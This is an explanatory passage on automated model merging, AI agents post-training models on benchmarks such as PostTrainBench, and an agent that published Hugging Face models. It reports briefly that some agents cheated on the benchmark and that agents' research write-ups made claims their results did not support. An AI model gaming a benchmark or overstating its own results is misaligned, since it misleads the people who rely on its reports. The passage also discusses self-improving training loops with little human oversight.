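The first experiment started with random networks of 19,210 weights each. M2N2 reached about the same accuracy at reading digits as CMA-ES applied directly to the weights, and ten runs took about an hour, compared with 15 hours for CMA-ES. Split points and mate choice made little difference, but weakening the competition made the search stall earlier and at a worse result. This was the first use of merging to evolve models from scratch. However, M2N2 relied on random noise for new variation, and Sakana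 AI notes that random mutation doesn't work well on large models, so the experiment doesn't show how to breed a language model from scratch.

The second experiment merged WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to act in simulated environments such as an online shop. Both are language models with 7 billion weights. Each method could evaluate 1,000 candidates, and the scores are averages of three runs.

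| Model or method | School maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (parent) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol (parent) | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES, one share per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.1 |
| M2N2 without mate choice | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

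M2N2 came first, but its child lost nearly half of WizardMath's ability at maths, so Sakana AI's summary for general readers is too favourable in describing the child as excelling at both tasks. Protecting diversity can't explain most of M2N2's lead over CMA-ES, because the plain genetic algorithm, which lacks that protection, already beat CMA-ES by 11 points, and the complete M2N2 added another 3.4. The split points made a visible difference, but mate choice added half a point, less than the variation between runs.

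In the third experiment, M2N2 merged four image generators, selecting for how well the pictures matched Japanese captions. On 10,000 test images, the child scored 84.85% for similarity to the real photograph, against 84.67% for a CMA-ES merge and 83.97% for the best parent. The child could also still generate pictures from English captions, although the search never tested this. Its pictures from Japanese captions and from their English translations had a similarity of 0.787, compared with 0.701 for the Japanese parent.

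Sakana AI also suggests that models which evolve together should stay compatible, because a model that drifted too far from the others would leave no working offspring. Separate species might form, with members that could merge only with each other. Sakana AI hasn't tested this.

### AC/DC: tests that change with the models

In M2N2, people still choose the data points, and a fixed test eventually stops separating good models from better ones. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, give the job of writing tests to a large language model, which they call the scientist. Their system, AC/DC, comes from the same company and appeared in April 2026. It starts with at least three seed models fine-tuned from one base (a general assistant, a coding model and a maths model in the main experiments) and a few hand-written tasks. Each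 generation then goes as follows:

1. The program picks parents at random from up to 16 active models, adds their task vectors in random proportions, and mutates the results by adding noise to the 256 largest singular values of a weight grid. This gives eight children.
2. Each child attempts 250 tasks. The program records its passes and fails as a string of ones and zeros, its skill vector.
3. A judge model reads the child's answers to three tasks. If they are gibberish, the program discards the child. The answers don't have to be correct.
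4. The program keeps the top scorer. It ranks the other models by the tasks they solve that higher-scoring models fail, with more weight on hard tasks, and keeps the best of those.

Every five generations, the scientist revises the tests. The program gives it an existing task and, depending on how many models passed, prompts it to write a harder version, an easier one or something new. The scientist writes a question and a short Python script to mark the answers. It then tries the task itself and has up to three rounds to fix mistakes. The program rejects tasks too similar to earlier ones. It also removes any task that no model can solve and restores the task it was based on, because a task that every model fails can't help choose between them.

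A run lasts 50 generations and takes about 324 GPU-hours. It ends with around 80 models and 1,000 accepted tasks, having rejected about as many tasks. The program then picks three or eight models that together solve as many of the accepted tasks as possible.

One family tree shows why keeping weaker models can be useful. A model produced in generation 14 scored 0.476 on the tasks used at the time, lower than both its parents (0.528 and 0.488). A search that kept only improvements would have discarded it, but it became an ancestor of a model in the final group.

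### How good are the machine-written tests?

The tasks include legal arguments, short stories, regular expressions and the area of a segment of a circle. Three reviewers looked at a sample of 45 and judged 98% of them correct, meaning clear, consistent and solvable. They thought 69% were unlike the usual benchmarks. However, they were told to judge the question and ignore the implementation, so the study is weak evidence about the marking, which selects the models.

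Some of the published examples contain marking errors. One task is to write a function that finds the longest common subsequence of two lists, and one of its checks lists ABCDE as the answer for ABCDE and EDCBA. The true answer is a single letter, so a correct program fails the check. The filter for unsolved tasks should catch some of these errors.

A breeding program that writes its own tests can't catch wrong answers that pass them. Dai and colleagues present a proof of Bertrand's postulate (that there is always a prime between n and 2n) as a case where an evolved model succeeded and all the seed models failed. The proof depends on the claim that every prime factor of 2n! − 1 lies between n and 2n. For n = 4 that number is 47, which is prime and not between 4 and 8. The proof is therefore wrong, but the system counted it as a success. For open-ended tasks like this, the marking program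 uses the scientist model as the judge, so the same model writes the questions and judges the answers.

### Coverage

Dai and colleagues measure a group of models by its Coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. On a four-question test, if one model gets only questions 1 and 2 right and another gets only 2 and 3 right, their Coverage is 75%, though each model scores 50%.

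Coverage shows whether models have complementary skills, but it also rises with every extra attempt. Twenty untrained digit readers, each right one time in ten, would cover 1 − 0.9²⁰ of the images, or about 88%. Guessing also inflates coverage on multiple-choice questions, so Dai and colleagues removed the options and had a judge model mark the answers. They also compared each group with the general seed model, which answered the same number of times with some randomness. The table below gives averages over eight benchmarks, with eight answers per question. The last two columns come from a separate test in which a selection method chose one of the eight answers.

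| Model family | Coverage, evolved group | Coverage, general model | Coverage, three seed models | One answer, evolved group | One answer, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 70.2 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 69.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.8 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 60.4 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 58.8 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 65.5 | – | 58.1 | 60.8 |

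DeepSeek is the clear success. The evolved group beat both the general model and the three seed models by about seven points, so breeding added something that the seeds didn't have between them. For Qwen, the differences are small and go both ways. Sharing eight answers among the three seed models, with no breeding at all, did better than AC/DC in all three Qwen families. (The Qwen3 result depends on a score of 95.4 on one Python test where nothing else in the comparison got above 87. Without that test, AC/DC leads by half a point.)

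Many of the Llama merges produced gibberish, and the evolved Llama group scored four points below the general model. Dai and colleagues report an average lead of 2.0 points over the general model, but that average excludes Llama. With Llama included, the lead is 0.8 points.

They also emphasize that groups of small models beat much larger ones, including GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But the larger models answered only once. In every family, the general seed model also beat the larger model when it had eight attempts, so most of that advantage comes from the number of attempts.

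Users generally need one answer, so a group that contains the right answer isn't much use unless something can reliably pick it out. When Dai and colleagues tried using judge models and a model trained to score answers to do this, most of the benefit disappeared. Apart from DeepSeek, the evolved groups scored within a point of the general model or behind it, and GPT-4o's single answers beat all five groups by 1 to 15 points.

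It is also unclear how much the changing tests contributed. Dai and colleagues credit them with 3.6 points of Coverage for eight Qwen2.5 models. But the group used to represent fixed tests came from generation 5 of an existing run, so it had also had only a tenth of the breeding. They assume it would have improved little with more time. A somewhat better comparison used Qwen2 and the same selection rule on 200 fixed benchmark problems. That search reached 66.5, and AC/DC reached 69.0 without seeing any benchmark problems except those among its seed tasks. However, AC/DC selected on about five times as many tasks, so variety alone may explain the difference.

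### Who chose what

Between the first and last generations, no person made any decisions in AC/DC. Software chose the parents, built the children, wrote and marked the tests, and decided which models survived. AC/DC is therefore a closed loop by the definition used here, though it lasts for a single run and publishes nothing. Unlike EvoGM, it didn't depend on a test that people had picked.

People's choices before the run still had a large effect, especially the choice of seed models. Dai and colleagues first tried Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 coding and maths models, which merged very badly, and got their good results with two fine-tunes by other users of the Hub. They tried to predict which seeds would merge well from the distances between their weights. The predictions were right for four combinations out of five, but five is too few to rely on. In practice, they learned to expect a poor result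 when many of the early children produced gibberish.

The choice of seed tasks had a surprisingly large effect. There were only four: two short programming exercises, a law question about a fallen tree and a school maths problem. For Qwen2.5, leaving out one hand-written programming exercise raised Coverage on general knowledge by 5.5 points and lowered it on a coding test by 3. The scores in the table come from the run without that exercise. On the five benchmarks that allow a direct comparison, that run averaged 68.2, the general model 66.9 and the runs with all four seed tasks 65.2. AC/DC therefore averaged higher than the general model only when that exercise was left out.

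People also chose the scientist, which never evolves, and wrote its instructions, including what makes a task interesting. They set the filters and decided to stop at 50 generations. When Dai and colleagues replaced the scientist with a newer and much larger model, the new model produced about half as many usable tasks and the final Coverage fell by 1.4 points, probably because they had tuned the prompts and length limits to the old one.

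So people no longer wrote the selection criterion, only the rules for producing it. This is still human selection, but it gives people less control than writing the criterion directly. The researchers had to run the system again to learn the effect of dropping one exercise.

Like other merging methods, AC/DC mainly recombines abilities its seed models already had. Dai and colleagues suggest adding fine-tuning to the loop so that the models could gain abilities none of their ancestors had.

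## Can AI agents train a better model without an engineer?

Fine-tuning can give a model skills that merging can't, but it is harder to automate. Someone has to find examples of the skill, put them in the right format, write the training code, fix it when it crashes and check whether the new model is better.

This work is part of post-training, which turns a pretrained model (a base model) into a useful one. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that a program can check are correct.

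### Ten hours with Opus 4.5

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of an agent training a model alone. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, which lets it run commands, edit files and search the web. It had one H100 GPU and ten hours to improve the base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of completing short Python functions from their descriptions.

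Opus began by listing seven tasks, checking the clock and confirming that it had the graphics card. It ran the untrained model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. It then searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a training script. The script discarded any exercise that defined a function with the same name as one in the test, using a list of more than 70 names.

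The first training run failed because it hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. Opus had set the script to go through about 203,000 examples twice, which would have taken about 15 hours at that speed, more than the budget allowed.

With just under four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained the model on them in one pass. The test program couldn't load the result. Opus worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs a configuration file for them, and downloaded the file. The model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems. Another round of training, with two passes through 30,000 examples, raised this to 37.3%, and Opus copied that model into the submission folder.

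The session took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. Opus's usage cost $4.62, and renting the H100 for ten hours costs up to about $30. One run took more than half of that time and produced nothing, but no engineer had to step in. The researchers set the goal and paid for the session, while Opus proposed, built and scored the variants and chose which to keep.

### Four models and seven tests

That log covers one of the 28 tasks in PostTrainBench. Each task pairs one of four base models with one of seven tests. The models are Gemma-3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and two sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The agent gets one H100, ten hours, internet access and a script that runs the test, but no training data or starter code. It may not train on the test questions, change the script or submit a different model. A language model audits each run, and if it finds cheating, the run gets the untrained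 model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average, in which the weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score).

The official score comes from the versions that the models' developers post-trained themselves. A test therefore counts for more if official post-training improved it less. Competition maths, with a gap of 27.5 points, makes up about 23% of the total, and function calling, with a gap of 83.5, makes up about 7%. (Function calling means choosing a software function and filling in its arguments exactly.)

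In March 2026 the best agent on *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, while the official models scored 51.1%. The later conference version of the paper puts the best agent at 27.9%. In July the organizers released version 1.1 of the benchmark, hardened against cheating. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and others, lists the public results for newer agents. The highest is 36.2%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the company's coding agent, followed by Opus 4.8 at about 33% and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 at 32%.

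| Test | Base models | Base models shown examples | Opus 4.6, March version | GPT-5.6 Sol, later public result | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
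| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Python (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The most important column for interpreting the March result is the one for base models given examples. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but the base models average 8.5%. Without any training, putting a few solved examples in the prompt and dropping the chat formatting raises the overall score from 7.5% to 18.1%.

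The models Opus 4.6 trained scored only five points higher than the base models with examples, and the function-calling test accounts for the entire lead. On four of the other six tests, the base models with examples did slightly better. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach around 30% fairly easily, mainly by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol is 18 points ahead of the base models given examples, and function calling accounts for only about seven of those points. Its large gains in school maths and Python are hard to attribute to formatting. Its gains in competition maths and creative writing are much smaller relative to what the official models can do.

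### Where the agents won

In the March study, agents beat the developer's own version of a model in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. This second win is more impressive than its margin suggests, because Hugging Face had deliberately trained SmolLM3 to use tools. The third was Gemma on GPQA, at 33% against 31%. That gap is about nine questions out of 448, in the best of many runs, so it is weak evidence of a real improvement.

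The developers needed models that could chat, code, reason, handle several languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agents' models only had to do well on one test, even if they got worse at everything else. The agents used ten hours on one GPU, compared with thousands of GPU-hours for a typical official version. Their wins are good evidence that an agent can produce a specialist model with little computing, but poor evidence that it could replace the team that made the general model, because nobody measured what the agents' models had lost.

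The agents were also conservative, all relying mainly on supervised fine-tuning though they were free to use any method. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. The agents mostly rewrote the same kind of script with different data or settings, in one case producing up to ten versions. Many stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, though they had ten, and when Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before reaching ten.

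### Writing down what engineers know

An experienced engineer knows to do a short trial run before a long one. Opus 4.5 skipped this step and lost nearly six hours. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) puts this kind of knowledge into written procedures and scripts for the agent to follow.

The procedures divide the work into data, training, evaluation, and planning with a log. Before building a dataset, the agent must check how the test presents its questions. It must use one fixed training library and do a small validation run before a full one. After each evaluation, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and classifies the main failures as problems of data, training, or answer format. It then writes a log entry and sets a goal and success criterion for the next round.

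With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and the score of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.1 to 19.6. Most of GPT-5.4's gain came from the smallest Qwen model, and its score on Gemma fell by a point.

Yu and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time, using only the 4-billion-weight Qwen. The full system scored 32.6 and the plain agent, which had none of the procedures, scored 26.7. Removing the training procedures lowered the full system's score to 20.2, and removing the evaluation or planning procedures lowered it to about 24 in each case. Because all three scores are below the plain agent's, the drops don't show how much each part adds by itself. The same is true of Darwin's ablation. The failure counts are more informative. Removing the evaluation procedures tripled the share of evaluation commands that failed, from 7.6% to 22.8%.

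The gain from AutoTrainess is about as large as the difference between two laboratories running the same agent. Plain GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 20.2 in the March study and 19.0 in the later public results, but 23.2 when Yu and colleagues ran it, even though they used an H20, a less powerful card than the H100. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires a margin of several points. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable, but scores still vary between runs. When Rank and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times, an agent's total typically had a standard deviation of about two points, and Opus 4.5's was 4.5 points.

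### Getting an agent to change its mind

Procedures make an agent more reliable, but they don't necessarily stop it from spending ten hours refining its first idea. One remedy is to organize the experiments as a tree, so the agent can return to an earlier result and try a different direction. TREX, a 2026 system from Ma and colleagues, explores fine-tuning options this way.

TrainExplorer goes further by giving a planning agent summaries of more than 300 papers on training methods and data, compiled by the system's developers. At the start of a run, this agent reads the summaries that seem relevant and draws up a list of strategies. Three more agents then work in a loop. The first picks an earlier experiment as the parent and proposes a change, the second writes and runs the code, and the third compares the new model with the parent's.

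Each experiment changes only one component. Suppose an agent adds worked reasoning to its data and also changes how the training program packs examples together, and the score rises by three points. The agent can't tell which change helped, or whether one helped by five points and the other hurt by two. Changing one component at a time takes more experiments, but the agent learns something from each.

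*TrainExplorer* reports a score of 39.0 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as the agent. The same model has a public score of 31.7 in plain Claude Code and scored 32.9 in a rival framework that the researchers ran themselves. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source between consecutive training runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On the smallest Qwen model, TrainExplorer's score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the planning stage and to 34.2 when experiments could change several things at once.

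This is the highest score in any of these papers, and the six-point lead over the rival framework is larger than the usual variation between runs. The lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is under three points and comes from comparing runs by different teams, so it may not be real.

Like Darwin, TrainExplorer picks its winner by benchmark score, so part of the winning score is probably luck. It tests the winner three more times, but on the same questions. Luck in competition maths especially affects the total, because that test has only 30 questions and the largest weight. One more correct answer from each of the four base models adds about 0.75 points to the total. In one comparison over time, TrainExplorer's best competition maths score rose from 4 questions out of 30 at five hours to 10 at ten hours. Its final average across the four models was 11.4%, or between three and four questions.

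Both systems get a large part of their improvement from human knowledge, which the agents apply without supervision. Yu and colleagues wrote down engineers' habits, and TrainExplorer's library consists of published research.

### A model that has learned to train models

The procedures in AutoTrainess are files, so an agent loses their benefit if it loses access to them, and copying the agent's weights doesn't copy the files. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the skill into an open-weight model.

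The first step was to collect many practice tasks. An automatic pipeline searched three years of papers from leading conferences, plus an existing evaluation platform, for datasets with a usable test. It found 547 candidates and got 315 of them running. It then dropped tasks with unreliable scores and tasks that couldn't separate a strong model from a weak one. For instance, a 4-billion-weight base model and the much stronger GPT-5-mini had to score at least ten points apart. That left 281 tasks in ten subject areas.

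Frontier models then had up to five hours to attempt each task, while the system recorded what they did. Gao and colleagues discarded sessions where the agent cheated, where the final model was no better than the one it started from, or where the agent showed bad habits, such as trying one setting after another without looking at any wrong answers. They then trained two Qwen models to imitate the remaining 324 sessions.

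The larger model, with 35 billion weights, improved its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 29.95, and the smaller, with 9 billion, from 7.7 to 16.5. Before the training, the larger model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks, and its final submission beat the base model in 11. Afterwards it completed a run in all 28 and beat the base model in 26. Much of the gain therefore came from getting training to work at all. The share of its training rounds that brought an improvement also rose, from 25% to 35%.

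Gao and colleagues also ran several other agents under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 scored 26.2, GPT-5.5 27.8, GLM-5.2 29.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.4. All the agents had AutoTrainess's procedures, a weaker graphics card than the official one, and local copies of datasets that agents on the public leaderboard had used. The local data makes the job easier and the weaker card makes it harder, but these differences seem to have roughly cancelled out for GPT-5.5, since its official score is 27.2.

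The new model's score is slightly above GLM-5.2's, although the models that supplied the training sessions were weaker than GLM-5.2 at this work. The filtering may explain this. A student that sees only its teachers' successful sessions can end up more consistent than the teachers. In a shorter version of the benchmark, where 0 means no improvement and 100 means matching the official models, filtering sessions by behaviour alone gave a score of 30.7 and filtering by results alone gave 26.1. Using both filters gave 53.3. (More than half of the difference between the first score and the last comes from function calling, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

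Skill at training models has become heritable. A copy of a model that can train other models has the same skill, and a fine-tuned version will probably keep some of it. Selection can therefore act on this skill as it does on maths or coding, and a population could in principle contain models that survive because they are good at producing offspring.

However, only copies and fine-tunes of the agent inherit its skill at training models. A small Qwen model that the agent trains on school maths learns school maths but nothing about training models. To pass on the skill, the agent would have to teach a successor how to train models. Gao and colleagues point out that they did not use their models to train improved versions of those models. People also collected the sessions and decided which habits were bad.

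### Learning from a stronger model

A small model on a tight budget can learn fastest by imitating a large model already good at the task. PostTrainBench allows this kind of distillation if the agent runs the large model on its own GPU, but the agent may not generate training data with the paid OpenAI API used to grade some of the tests.

Gao and colleagues looked through the sessions and found that agents differed greatly in how often they used a larger teacher. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. GLM-5.2 used one in 2 of the 28 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the highest score, used one in 10 of them. Six of those ten tasks were from the health advice and creative writing tests. In its official runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 distilled only on those two tests.

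Four agents are too few to show that distillation caused the ranking, and DeepSeek did not use it in most tasks. The evidence is better for creative writing. A judge model compares pieces of writing, so there is no answer key to build training data from, and copying a good writer is the obvious alternative. Gao and colleagues found that large gains on this test often depended on a teacher model. Their own model's training sessions included no distillation, and creative writing was one of its weak spots.

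Much public training data is already distilled from other models, so counting only the runs that loaded a teacher onto the GPU understates how common distillation is. For school maths, the model trained by Gao and colleagues chose two public collections, MetaMathQA and OpenMathInstruct-2. Researchers made the first with GPT-3.5 and the second with the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights. An agent that fine-tunes a model on these collections passes on the abilities of larger models, even if it never runs one.

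Distillation doesn't in itself make the comparison with official models unfair, since the developers use it too. Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones, and Google used distillation for Gemma 3. But it means that scores can rise without any gain in the agents' skill, because the four base models in PostTrainBench stay the same while the teachers and datasets that agents can download keep improving. This may explain some of the rise from 23% to the high thirties, but the published scores don't show how much.

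Distillation also makes a breeding program depend on outside models. If every generation learns from the same teacher, the children will tend to approach the teacher's level and then stop improving, unless the program also uses something like reinforcement learning or switches to a better teacher.

### Inventing a method

In PostTrainBench, an agent can do well with published methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on whether agents can invent a new one. The researchers chose a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked agents that had never seen the SDPO paper to find a technique that improved training by as much.

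The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups contained claims that the results didn't support. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about SDPO, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent methods. GPT-5.6 Sol also has the highest public PostTrainBench score listed above, so an agent can be good at ordinary post-training and still have little success at inventing methods.

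The test sets a high bar. Epoch chose SDPO because it worked, and most ideas that human researchers try don't. A fairer comparison would be with a human researcher who has the same budget and starts without the idea. That researcher might well score below 100% too. The test also covers only one invention. Still, the agents fell so far short that these objections don't change the conclusion.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research with less clearly defined goals. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both pieces of research. The graders knew the problems better than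 an ordinary reviewer would, though they had also spent months on their own answers and may have been hard to please.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two cases, argues that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. PostTrainBench is one of these tests. The training agent gets a score after every attempt, so it can tell whether it is making progress, while a researcher often has to decide what would count as progress.

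These findings may not hold for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR conclude from tests of public models in November that the relevant abilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

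A breeding loop can do a lot without inventing new methods. It needs working variants and a score to rank them by, and agents can already produce the variants for tens of dollars each. The agents combine a known recipe with suitable data, as do most people who fine-tune models for the Hub. Without new methods or better teachers, though, the loop can improve models only as far as existing recipes allow.

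The experiments so far are also small. They cover models with up to 4 billion weights, and each agent improves one skill at a time. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because it takes so many resources. OpenRSI, a research community with university partners, is planning tests closer to that scale. One of its sample tasks, post-training a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, would use 20,864 H100-hours per run, about two thousand times the PostTrainBench budget. Each run would cost $52,000 to $63,000 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues assume.

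## What happens when an agent publishes its models and follows the downloads?

The agents in PostTrainBench left their models in a submission folder, where a test program scored them but nobody used them. If an agent publishes its models instead, other people can use them, and the agent can work from download counts as well as a test score. Tools that let an agent upload the models it trains have been public since late 2025.

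### Training and uploading on request

Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) introduced Hugging Face Skills, a set of instructions and scripts for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Like the procedures in AutoTrainess, they contain things an engineer would know, such as which graphics card suits each size of model and how to check a dataset's format before paying for a long run. In the main example, a user asks the agent in one sentence to fine-tune a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on programming problems. The agent picks a card that rents for about $0.75 an hour, estimates that the job will take 20 minutes and cost 30 cents, and asks whether to submit it. If the user agrees, the job runs on Hugging Face's computers and automatically uploads the finished model to the Hub.

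The user approves both training and uploading with a single answer, so they agree to upload a model that doesn't exist yet. They can delete it afterwards, but nothing requires them to look at it before it's uploaded.

ML Intern, an open-source agent that Hugging Face released in April 2026, searches for papers and datasets, writes the code, trains and evaluates the model, and publishes it. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* describes two modes. In interactive mode, the agent asks for approval before risky steps, including those that cost money. In headless mode, it approves its own actions and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit, 300 turns by default. KDnuggets suggests headless mode for scheduled nightly experiments. A person would then write the prompt once and might never approve anything again, but each run would start from the same prompt unless someone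 arranged for it to use the earlier results.

In Hugging Face's showcase for ML Intern, the agent raised a small Qwen model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, from about 10% to about 32% in under ten hours. The model probably started so low because it gave answers in the wrong format, as with the base models in PostTrainBench, and fixing the format could account for most of the gain.

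Sharma and Abid (2026), in *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself*, describe six models that one of them made by sending chat requests to ML Intern. The first is a smaller version of the model that rewrites users' prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1. The original has 9 billion weights, needs about 20 GB of memory and produces thousands of tokens of reasoning before it writes a paragraph. The Hub had only compressed copies of it. ML Intern ran the original on 8,797 example requests and trained a model with 0.8 billion weights on the answers. The smaller model was ready the next day, runs without a graphics card and uses about a quarter as many tokens. The computing cost $16. Its output is valid 99.7% of the time, though that figure probably reflects the format of the output more than the quality of the rewritten prompts.

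A person noticed each gap, described the model that would fill it and approved a budget. Hessling did much the same with his merge, but he also had to build the model himself.

### AutoMerger

AutoMerger, the random merging bot that Akiba and colleagues describe, had been publishing models without this kind of request since 2024. Maxime Labonne built it and ran it on the Hub. According to kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, it chose SLERP with 40% probability and DARE-TIES with 60%. In a version of its source code on Hugging Face, the odds are instead 30% and 60%, with the other 10% for a third method. AutoMerger also wrote the documentation for each merge from a template.

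In July 2024, the bot's account on Hugging Face had 101 followers, and Labonne had paused the bot. A merge called YamshadowExperiment28-7B showed 4,070 downloads and 23 likes, one of them from the bot's own account.

So a program could find users for its models without understanding what they wanted. But the downloads had no effect on what it did next. A child's leaderboard score decided whether it could become a parent, so being used by thousands of people did not improve a merge's chances.

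Programs of this kind still publish on the Hub. PocketWeights' *AutoMerge-6e703cda*, from 2026, is an automated merge of a small fine-tuned Qwen model with its base model. The base model's task vector is zero, so if the program used a weighted average, the merge only removed part of the fine-tuning.

### Horizon

*Horizon Labs Report*, by Wuhrmann, Schmotz and colleagues, describes an agent called Horizon, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inside Claude Code. In autumn 2026, the Tübingen research group gave Horizon a blank Hugging Face account and the goal of earning real adoption there. They left it running for seven weeks and let it decide what to make.

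Horizon had a weekly allowance of about 500 GPU-hours, one GitHub account and a ticket system for sending requests to the researchers. It used just over 600 GPU-hours in total, less than a fifth of its total allowance. The language model processed about 1.9 billion tokens, but 96% were earlier text read back from a cache at a lower price, and it wrote only 3.1 million. At Anthropic's public prices, this would have cost about $1,030. At the $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for an H100, the GPU time would add about $1,800, bringing the total to roughly $75 for each of the 38 models Horizon published.

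All 38 are small, with between 141 and 568 million weights, and most are fine-tunes of mmBERT, an open-weight model that reads text in many languages. Models of this kind don't hold conversations. Each does one narrow job, usually as a component in someone else's software. The five most downloaded families account for about 70% of the total:

| Family | What it does | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Injection guard | Detects text meant to hijack an AI system with hidden instructions | 17,000 |
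| Punctuation | Adds punctuation to raw text such as transcripts | 7,600 |
| Reranker | Sorts search results by relevance | 6,400 |
| Zero-shot classifier | Sorts text into categories that the user names on the spot | 3,700 |
| Toxicity | Detects abusive text | 3,500 |
| All 38 models | | 55,000 |

### The daily cycle

The Hub refreshes its download counts at about 10 am UTC, and Horizon started at about that time each day. It logged the new numbers, checked which of its models people downloaded most and decided whether any were worth improving. On October 4, for example, it noted that demand was clearly for the injection guard and began looking for the guard's weakest areas. If it decided to train a model, it looked for public datasets and used two larger open-weight models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, to label examples or write new ones. It then trained several candidates, released one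 and waited for the next day's numbers.

The agent did almost nothing on most days. It worked an average of 16 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the seven weeks, while training jobs ran for much longer without it.

Horizon had no download counts of its own for a product that didn't exist yet, so it used other people's. Wuhrmann and colleagues went through its logs and found five considerations that guided its choice of new models:

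- **Demand.** Are people already downloading similar models? Horizon chose to build a zero-shot classifier after seeing that one existing model had about 3 million downloads a month and another 1.8 million.
- **Improvement.** Can a new model offer more languages, a looser licence, lower running costs or easier integration? For a model that finds personal information so that software can remove it, Horizon planned a small multilingual version that would also run in a web browser.
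- **Feasibility.** Are there suitable training data and a credible test? It rejected a detector of formal language because it could find no open multilingual test.
- **Reuse.** Can it use data and code that it already has? A classifier of web pages reused documents that Horizon had sampled for an earlier model.
- **Distribution.** Can people switch to the new model without rebuilding their software? Horizon read the source code of a popular punctuation package and gave its own model the same labels, so that users could swap it in.

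It also turned down a classifier for mental-health risk because the subject was sensitive, and a news-topic classifier because an existing model already did the job well. It chose to build an irony detector instead, but never released it.

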